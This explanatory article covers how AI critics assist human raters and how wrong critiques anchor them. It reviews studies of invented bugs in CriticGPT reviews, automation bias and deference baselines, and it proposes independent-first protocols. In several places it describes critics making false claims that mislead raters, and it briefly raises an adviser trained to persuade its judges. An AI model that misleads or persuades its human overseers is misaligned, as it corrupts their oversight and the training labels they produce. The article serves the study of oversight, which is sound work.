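# Evaluation protocols that keep raters from anchoring on a mistaken critic

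## How critics assist raters, and what anchoring means

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, pay or ask people called raters to judge the quality or correctness of the models' output. Depending on the job, a rater scores an answer out of ten, picks the better of two answers, or marks a program as correct or flawed.

Developers use these judgments in training and in evaluation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, the developer collects ratings, fits a second model that predicts them, and then adjusts the language model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. In evaluation, ratings help the developer decide whether a model is accurate or safe enough to release. Raters' mistakes affect both uses. For example, if raters consistently give high marks to code that looks tidy but fails on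 unusual input, training will produce more such code. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the human rater as "fast becoming the weak link", because outputs grow longer and more complex with each generation of models while raters still work under time pressure.

Models can also rate outputs, and some are more accurate than a typical paid rater. Human ratings are still valuable because people and models make different mistakes. On 3,957 test questions, Shi and colleagues found that committees of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of all the questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. These corrections are much of what a developer pays raters for, and a bad critic can cause raters to miss them.

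A critic is a model, or sometimes a person, that writes a critique of an output for the rater to read. A critique consists of one or more claims that something is wrong with the output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call this "rater assistance". Code review shows why it is useful. When McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paid reviewers who wrote critiques took a median of about fifty minutes per example, and some didn't know the programming libraries involved. A critic can list suspected flaws far faster, and it may know the library.

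A critic can also be wrong. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained that some were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant.

### A false bug and a missed one

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a function with a one-line body, `return sum(range(1, n + 1))`. This is correct because Python's `range` leaves out its end point, so for n = 3 the function adds 1, 2 and 3 and returns 6. A rater reads it and thinks it deserves 8 out of 10, minus two points for missing documentation.

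The critic comments on the line that the range runs to n + 1, so the function adds one number too many and should stop at n. It recommends a score of 3. The claim is false but plausible, since programmers often make off-by-one errors. A rater who is a little rusty in Python could easily believe it.

In a variant of this example, the user also wants the function to raise an error for negative numbers. The same line is now flawed, because it returns 0 for n = −5 instead of raising an error. The critic repeats its mistaken complaint about the range and doesn't mention negative numbers. A careful rater checks the range, correctly rejects the complaint, and passes the function. The verdict is still wrong, because the critique drew the rater's attention to the wrong part of the line.

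Automation researchers call these two failures commission errors and omission errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet* gives the standard definitions from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. A commission error is following an automated aid's inappropriate advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not detect it. Omission errors are easy to overlook because there is no advice to question. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured both kinds of error with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without software. Omission errors outnumbered commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of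 the three task conditions.

Code reviewers show a similar pattern. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted flaws in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers who started from the ChatGPT review kept 89% of its points and looked mainly at the lines it had commented on. They found more minor flaws than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. In a third condition, developers got a review that listed every planted flaw. They still focused on the lines it mentioned, and they still saved no time, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. So a better critic reduces the harm from flaws it fails to mention, but reviewers still look mainly where it points.

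A developer cannot eliminate both missed bugs and invented ones by tuning the critic. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. A critic's precision is the share of its claimed flaws that are real. A critic that reports a flaw only when it is nearly certain has high precision but misses more real flaws.

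### Anchoring, its neighbours, and justified deference

Anchoring happens when a value or claim that a rater saw early influences the final judgment more than it should as evidence. The idea goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people start from the first number they see and adjust too little. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* stresses that even random numbers with no bearing on the question shift estimates.

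The part of the definition about evidential worth matters most here because it separates learning from anchoring. A rater who lowers a score after reading a true critique has learned something, but one who runs the function, sees it return 6 for n = 3, and still gives it a 5 because the critic's score of 3 is on the screen has adjusted too little from the anchor.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a pilot in which four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages were similar (5.25 and 5.75), but the pilot raters disagreed far less. Four ratings can only illustrate the pattern, and nobody knows which set was closer to the truth.

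Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is right and to neglect contrary information. Because it depends on the source being a machine, one could in principle distinguish it from anchoring by attributing the same comment to a colleague. Automation bias should then weaken, while anchoring on the number 3 should remain. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence of their own, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The equivalent for raters is a critic that finds nothing wrong.

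Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. It differs from anchoring, which concerns how much weight a starting point gets. The existing belief may come from the critique, as when a rater accepts the range claim and then scans the code for further signs of carelessness. It may also be the rater's own, as when someone who has settled on an 8 dismisses a true comment about negative numbers.

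Over-reliance is following the critic when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance from trust because trust is a state of mind, and people may rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. Any of the three biases can lead to over-reliance, but so can good reasoning.

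Suppose that on some type of program a rater working alone gives the right verdict 70% of the time and the critic 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the rater is right on 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of programs, and only the critic is right on 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. The critic is therefore right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%. A rater who cannot check the particular claim, perhaps because it concerns an unfamiliar library, does best to accept the critic's verdict every time, even though this means over-relying in about one disagreement in five.

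Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision-maker who knows the odds and sees the same information. When the AI's recommendation differs from the human's, someone over-relies if they choose the AI's more often than the rational decision-maker would, and under-relies if they choose it less often. The paper divides the lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions, even at a sensible overall rate.

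Guo and colleagues' definition is stricter than the hindsight definition that most experimenters use, and it allows two seemingly conflicting findings to both be true. Teams of people and AI often do better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance. Yet when researchers sort the errors by hindsight, most are cases of accepting bad advice, which looks like over-reliance. The stricter definition is harder to apply because the experimenter has to estimate the odds, while counting in hindsight requires only an answer key. Most of the evidence on raters therefore consists of hindsight counts, so a high count of over-reliance is a reason to ask whether raters could have known better.

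In the range example, a rater can settle the matter in less than a minute by running the function with n = 3, and so has little excuse for deferring to the critic.

### Four outcomes of a disagreement

When the verdict is a choice such as correct or flawed, a disagreement between rater and critic can end in four ways. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed, shown here with the critic in the adviser's place.

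| First verdict | Critic | Final verdict | Outcome | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance | Rater passes the sound function, reads the false range claim, still passes it |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance | Rater passes the sound function, reads the false range claim, fails it |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the critic | Rater overlooks the negative numbers, reads a true comment about them, fails the function |
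| Wrong | Right | Kept | Under-reliance | Rater overlooks the negative numbers, reads a true comment about them, still passes the function |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is how often a rater who starts out right keeps their answer when the critic is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often a rater who starts out wrong switches when the critic is right. Suppose a rater starts out right against a wrong critic on 20 programs and keeps their answer on 15. The same rater starts out wrong against a right critic on 50 programs and switches on 40. The ratios are 15/20 = 0.75 and 40/50 = 0.80. Ideally both would be 1.

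The overall rate at which raters follow the critic doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right or when it is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. If they override it only when it is wrong, their accuracy is 100%. If they override it only when it is right, their accuracy is 33.3%.

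The table leaves out cases where the rater's first verdict already matches the critic's, because there is no way to tell whether the rater relied on the critic or simply held the same view. Not all experiments exclude these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten used an older convention that counts any wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong from the start. Another ten used Schemmer's scheme. Over-reliance rates from the two groups are not comparable.

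### Weight of advice

Scores allow a finer measure, because a rater can move part of the way. Psychologists study this with the judge–advisor system, in which a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

In the running example, the rater's initial score is 8, the critic's score is 3, and the final score is 5. The weight is (5 − 8) / (3 − 8) = −3 / −5 = 0.6, so the rater moved 60% of the way to the critic's score. A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the advice, and 1 means the rater adopted it fully. A value above 1 means the rater overshot the advice, and a negative value means the rater moved away from it. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the initial score, because the formula divides by a small number. If the critic had recommended 7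 and the rater had settled on 6 after spotting an unrelated fault, the weight would be 2. The weight can't be calculated if the critic's score equals the initial score, or if the critique lists flaws without giving a score.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% toward neutral ones and 48% toward those who sounded good. Compared with these figures, 0.6 is on the high side, but that alone does not show anchoring. If the critic had reported a real and fatal bug, 0.6 would have been too little. But the range claim was false and easy to check, so it did not justify any movement.

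*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes the usual finding as "egocentric advice discounting", meaning that people on average give their own estimate too much weight rather than accept whatever a machine tells them. One proposed cause is that they anchor on their own first number. This finding may differ from those in the automation literature partly because judge–advisor experiments have people commit to an estimate before the advice arrives.

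### Why the first judgment matters, and what recording it changes

Measuring one person's over-reliance requires a record of their initial judgment. If the rater in the example sees the critique first and gives a 5, the critique may have lowered the score from an 8, or the rater may have given the function a 5 anyway. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had participants decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

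The alternative is to compare a group of raters who have the critic with a group who don't. This can show that the critic lowers average accuracy when it is wrong, but not which raters it misled or on which programs.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes two ways that recording a first judgment could change how raters respond to advice. Raters who have already worked out an answer can compare it with the advice and may notice a conflict they would otherwise miss. However, they may also defend their answer against good advice. An experiment that records first judgments therefore measures reliance under an independent-first protocol, in which raters record a judgment before seeing the critique and may then revise it. Its results may not carry over to a critic-first protocol, in which raters see the critique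 before recording anything.

The first judgment also doesn't stay free of the critic's influence for long. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose illnesses with the help of an AI, giving an estimate before and after each piece of advice. They noticed that repeated use of the AI could shift even the estimates people made before seeing its advice. A rater who has read two hundred critiques about off-by-one errors will probably start looking for them unprompted. This counts as training if the critic is usually right about them. Otherwise, the first judgment already contains part of the critic's mistake, and the measured over-reliance will be too low.

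### Counting accuracy and time

To compare protocols one needs a common account of their gains and losses. Let e be the critic's error rate, the share of items on which its verdict is wrong. Then:

accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy when the critic is right + e × accuracy when it is wrong

The error rate counts both false claims and missed flaws, so it differs from one minus precision. Suppose a critic reviews 100 programs, flags 40 and passes 60. If 8 of the flagged programs are sound, its precision is 80%. If 6 of the passed programs are flawed, its error rate is (8 + 6) / 100 = 14%.

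The formula can be applied to Shi and colleagues' data, in which raters saw AI suggestions instead of critiques. When raters chose among three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, or 16.1 points, on questions that it got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so the net change was 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points. In another condition, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right and fell by 14.4 points on those it got wrong. Gemini was wrong on about 36.6% of questions, so the net change was +2.0 points. With both aids, raters were much worse at catching the model's errors, but their overall accuracy changed little. Shi and colleagues do not present these differences between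 conditions as causal effects. They also sorted the questions by the model's own separate answers, which may differ from the suggestions that raters saw.

A protocol that helps raters resist wrong critiques can still lower their overall accuracy. Suppose a hypothetical critic is wrong on 5% of programs. Under a simple critic-first protocol, raters are 94% accurate when the critic is right and 40% accurate when it is wrong, so overall accuracy is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 40 = 91.3%. A stricter protocol makes raters more sceptical, which raises their accuracy to 70% when the critic is wrong. But they also reject some good critiques, so their accuracy when the critic is right falls to 90%. Overall accuracy drops to 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89.0%, because the 4-point loss applies to 95% of programs and the 30-point gain to only 5%.

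If a design gains G points when the critic is wrong and loses L points when the critic is right, it raises overall accuracy only if the critic's error rate, e, is greater than L / (L + G). Here that break-even rate is 4 / 34, or about 12%. With a critic that is wrong 20% of the time, the stricter design would be more accurate, at 86.0% compared with 83.2%. A design that works well with a poor critic may therefore be the wrong choice after the critic improves.

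A rater-hour is one hour of one rater's paid time. The number of correct labels per rater-hour is the number of ratings per hour multiplied by their accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study of fact-checking, unaided raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour with 75.1% accuracy, or about 19 correct labels per rater-hour. In the invented case, suppose raters get through 20 programs an hour under the simple protocol and 16 under the stricter one. With the 5% critic, the simple protocol produces 18.3 correct labels per hour and the stricter one produces 14.2. With the 20% critic, the stricter protocol is more accurate but still produces fewer correct labels per hour, 13.8 compared with 16.6.

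Reports of correct labels per rater-hour should also include accuracy. A rater who labels 60 programs an hour by coin toss gets about 30 right, but those labels are unsuitable for training a model.

Both measures also treat every wrong label as equally harmful, which may not be true. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases, and that consistent biases in the labels may degrade RLHF. Scattered mistakes partly cancel when a developer combines several ratings. In Jain and colleagues' data, taking the majority vote raised raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Voting helps much less if all the raters have read and believed the same false claim about `range`. In the invented case, wrong critiques account for 3 of the 8.7 wrong labels per hundred programs under the simple protocol, and for 1.5 of the 11 under the stricter one. A developer who worries mainly about errors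 that raters share could reasonably choose the stricter protocol despite its lower accuracy.

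## How wrong critiques have misled raters

To test whether wrong critiques mislead raters, researchers need outputs with known correct verdicts, some critiques known to be false, and a group of raters who see no critique. The early studies of AI critics lacked some of these because the researchers mainly wanted to know whether critics help raters find more flaws, which they do. The evidence of harm in these studies comes from side checks and is harder to interpret. Later experiments planted wrong verdicts or tracked how confident people became in them.

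### More real flaws and more false ones

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a language model that OpenAI had trained to criticise summaries. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws in it as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, though they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. Raters who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took slightly longer, roughly a minute for each extra flaw.

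The researchers made the model write critiques even of perfect summaries, so some were bound to be false. In one published sample, a summary has "principals" where it should have "principles". Three of the model's five critiques contain the right correction, and the other two are instructions to add a letter.

Saunders and colleagues worried that raters who saw many critiques sometimes accepted invalid ones, which would also raise the number of flaws listed. Among model-written summaries, raters working alone found fault with 54% and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while raters shown critiques found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Either true critiques or false but convincing ones could produce these differences.

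The researchers used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writer recorded this flaw and later judged whether each flaw that raters listed was real. Raters who saw critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters who didn't. The writers judged 71% of the listed flaws valid when raters saw critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the critiques barely changed the share of false complaints.

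The number of invalid flaws reported still rose. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. If those were 73% and 71% of all reported flaws, invalid flaws rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

That may be a good tradeoff when listing flaws, but the main danger when giving a verdict is a false complaint about a sound output, like the range claim about the correct Python function. The check didn't cover that case because every summary in it contained a planted flaw, so one more false complaint could hardly turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

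Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure verdicts directly. Raters picked the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with the combined choices of five people who had worked without help. Human-written critiques made raters significantly more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped the design because it needed so much labelling.

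### Invented bugs that got through review

Two years later OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic for code, from GPT-4. To test human–critic teams, McAleese and colleagues filled in the review form with the critic's comments, so contractors started from a finished review and had to remove whatever was wrong. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded a comment or added one of their own. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment had been less selective with ChatGPT's points.

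Other contractors then graded the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the assisted reviews to those by contractors alone in 60% of comparisons, and found them much more comprehensive. Invented bugs and nitpicks were much more common in CriticGPT's own reviews than in those by contractors alone, and the assisted reviews fell in between. So contractors removed some of the critic's false claims but kept others. A typical review took about fifty minutes, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

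The true rate of invented bugs may be higher than the graders reported, because graders can count only the invented bugs they recognise. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. In one of their published samples, CriticGPT objects that a short encryption program imports its library under the wrong name, which risks a clash with an older, insecure library, and that the program discards a tag needed to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critic's comments is invented, but they don't mark which. The critic is right about the tag and the risk of a clash, but wrong about the name, because the library does install itself under that name. A contractor who had never used the library would have to read its documentation to find this out.

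The team experiments used programs in which an earlier reviewer had already found a bug. Like the check by Saunders and colleagues, they don't show how often a false claim leads a rater to judge sound work as flawed.

Critics have improved much since GPT-4, but they still make false claims. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also report incorrect feedback from AI reviewers, which they blame on missing context, such as unwritten project knowledge or code outside the change under review.

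### Caught errors or persuaded raters

McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing sound outputs when they ran CriticGPT on answers that a rater had called "flawless" during ChatGPT's training. Where it reported a problem, they asked contractors to re-examine the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

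McAleese and colleagues treat the lowered ratings as errors that the critic caught. Many probably were, but the comparison can't show how many. Suppose CriticGPT criticised 100 answers. Contractors would mark down 24 if 24 had real flaws and they rejected every false critique, but also if only 6 had real flaws and they believed 18 false critiques. Nobody independently established which answers were flawed, and most weren't code, so contractors couldn't check them by running tests.

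The two percentages also appear to cover different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. A competent critic tends to pick out the worse answers, so contractors would probably have marked down more than 6% of the criticised answers without seeing the critiques. Part of the gap could therefore exist even if the critiques changed nobody's mind. To separate correctly identified problems from persuasion, researchers would need to have contractors re-rate the same criticised answers without the critiques, and to include some critiques the researchers knew to be false.

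In one of McAleese and colleagues' experiments, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic, an early version, had too little computing power to find such subtle bugs.

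### A wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grader.

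Any difference between the two labels suggests automation bias. Teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade when the harsh 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. For the lenient 5, the label made no significant difference.

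Most of the error thus had little to do with the AI label. The 5 was three points below the fair grade, and even when teachers thought a colleague had given it, their grades were almost halfway from the fair grade to the 5, although the list in front of them showed the right answer. Some of that gap may reflect how teachers grade anyway, since no group graded the exercise without seeing a 5. The AI label added a smaller error, and only when the suggested grade was too harsh. This matters for critics because falsely claiming a flaw is a harsh error.

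Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. That explanation is shaky, because they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions. The 5 came without written reasons. A plausible argument might have persuaded more teachers, or given them something to check and reject. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that over-reliance varied with the form of the assistance.

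Raters can also accept a mistake because correcting it takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. CriticGPT's pre-filled form may have had a similar effect, because a false comment stayed in the form unless the contractor removed or changed it.

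Software developers often ignore AI critics in their everyday work. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that 60% of valid comments by human reviewers led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools, depending on the tool. This suggests that developers rely on AI critics considerably less than they should. But a developer can skip an automated comment without immediate consequences, whereas a paid rater has to read the critique and reach a verdict. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that raters would resist a false claim.

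### Checking that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether time to check claims helps people reject false ones. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

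In this setup, a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. The participants' task was much like that of a rater deciding whether a critic's claim is true, although GPT-4 was defending an answer rather than listing flaws in someone else's.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and again after doing their own research, even on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. In their written explanations, they often treated finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote of finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

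Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose a participant thinks GPT-4 is 75% likely to be right, and research would turn up a clear contradiction in 30% of the cases where it is wrong and never where it is right. If the participant finds no contradiction, that probability rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 81%. But in the 30% of wrong cases where a contradiction turns up, confidence should drop to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to 0.7 × 81%, or about 57%. So people who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they research them, but the participants gained confidence.

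Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Participants may instead have given GPT-4 too little credit at first and moved towards a reasonable level of trust during their research. The wrong answers also came from only 12 questions, so misleading web pages on a few of them could have affected the average. Participants did show some discernment, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

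Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help overall, and in the first of two batches, participants who had it did slightly worse. Legal, medical and language experts later judged that only 39% of the questions written for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The longer version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants earned $17.50 per question, and that the second batch could earn $15 more for almost every correct answer. Their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Participants had also recorded an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but this did little to protect them, probably because those estimates were close to even odds and so left them little to defend.

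### The deference baseline

With GPT-4's answer and about 20 minutes of research, participants got 74% of the questions right, or 73% if they also had the research questions. Copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% and taken almost no time, while the participants, at three questions an hour, each produced about 2.2 correct labels an hour. Ten people who researched the questions without AI scored 73%, and the best two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants.

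Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any protocol for supervising a capable model with simply deferring to the model. Many earlier experiments made deference too easy to beat, because they assigned the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Deferring then scores only 50%, and people have no reason to expect the adviser to be right. When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published protocol with human judges that had beaten a frontier model free to choose its own answer. In their own preliminary experiment, a weaker model scored 75%. People who questioned it in conversation scored 69%, and those who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%.

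In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, participants who talked to a language model beat both the model alone and people alone, on a broad knowledge test and on questions about long stories. Bowman and colleagues credited the participants' questioning of the model. But when Recchia and colleagues examined the knowledge test transcripts, they found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best on questions where they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

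A person who defers to a model only on questions they can't answer can score higher than either would alone, without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 65% alone. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person defers on the questions they don't know, they score 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone. The gain disappears when the model knows everything the person knows.

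The transcripts support this account but don't prove it, because hard questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people use. The pattern was also absent from the questions about stories, where participants had five minutes and couldn't read the whole text, so they would seldom have known the answer without help.

The deference baseline is the accuracy a rater would get by always accepting the critic's verdict, which is one minus the critic's error rate. In the previous section's invented case, deferring to the critic that is wrong on 5% of programs would have scored 95%. Both protocols scored lower, at 91.3% and 89.0%, so a developer who paid raters to use either one would have gotten less accurate labels than by accepting the critic's verdicts. Both protocols beat the 80% baseline for the critic that is wrong 20% of the time.

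Accuracy is not the only reason to employ raters, however, since their corrections also show a developer where the critic fails. Deferring to the critic also works only while the critic's goal is to be right. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4 without special training in persuasion, and they acknowledge that an adviser trained to convince its judges would be a harder test.

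## Recording the rater's own judgment first

A rater must catch some of the critic's mistakes to do better than deferring to it. An independent-first protocol can make those mistakes easier to catch by giving the rater a judgment of their own to compare with the critique. Researchers call this kind of protocol a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment and makes the person think. Diagnostic checklists for doctors are another example.

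### What the rater records, and when

Judge–advisor experiments already record each participant's answer before showing the advice and again afterward, and some record more. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a version in which participants also rate their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the AI's advice. They have to identify the features the AI highlighted, which shows that they read its explanation.

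For a rater judging the Python function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, the steps could be:

1. The rater reads the request and the function, and runs it on a few inputs. The critique stays hidden.
2. The rater records a score, the reasons for it, and a confidence level, such as "8 out of 10; returns 6 for n = 3, as it should; no documentation; 90% sure it is correct".
3. The rater submits this record, and the critique appears.
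4. The rater checks the critic's claims, records a final score and confidence level, and gives a reason for any change.

The written reasons matter as much as the score. Suppose the critic says that the range runs one number too far. A score of "8" won't help the rater decide who is right, but the rater can refute the claim with an earlier note that the function returns 6 for n = 3.

Judging first may also help raters find flaws that the critic misses. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment looked mainly at the lines the critic had commented on. A rater who searches the whole function before seeing any comments has a better chance of considering cases the critic missed, such as negative numbers.

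The designer also has to decide what happens to the first judgment. If the rater can overwrite it after seeing the critique, the developer gets only one label and can't tell what the critique changed. Most experimenters lock the first entry and collect a second one. The developer can then train on the second label and use the first to measure over-reliance. In a stricter version, the first label stands as the rater's answer, and someone else handles any disagreement with the critic.

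A first judgment is only useful if the rater has looked at the evidence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products three times: after reading the seller's description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and after reading the other. Everyone had recorded an opinion before seeing any AI text, but the summary still moved their opinions, and it moved them more when it came before the reviews than after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position. An opinion based on the seller's description gave people little protection from the summary, while reading the reviews gave them more. By analogy, a score entered after a quick skim of the code probably wouldn't protect a rater much.

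### Whether raters have a view worth recording

Having raters record their own judgment first makes sense only if they can form a useful judgment unaided, writing it down helps them resist a wrong critique, they still change their minds when the critic is right, and the gain is worth the time.

How well raters can judge unaided depends on the task. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away found it only 8% of the time. The AI's advice lowered accuracy on these questions by about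 41 percentage points, which left a lot of room for improvement by a protocol that protected people's own judgment.

People in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment had far fewer correct first guesses to preserve. Their guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and recording them didn't stop people from moving towards the model's wrong answers.

When raters can't judge outputs reliably on their own, recording a first judgment takes time and gives them almost nothing to compare the critique with. A developer can check for this in advance by having raters judge, without the critic, a sample of outputs whose correct verdicts are known. A rater may also be reliable on some kinds of output, such as short Python functions, and close to guessing on others, such as code that uses an unfamiliar encryption library.

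### Resistance to wrong advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs for forcing people to think. In the "update" design, people chose an answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the "on demand" design, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the "wait" design, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. The comparison group saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of how confident the AI was.

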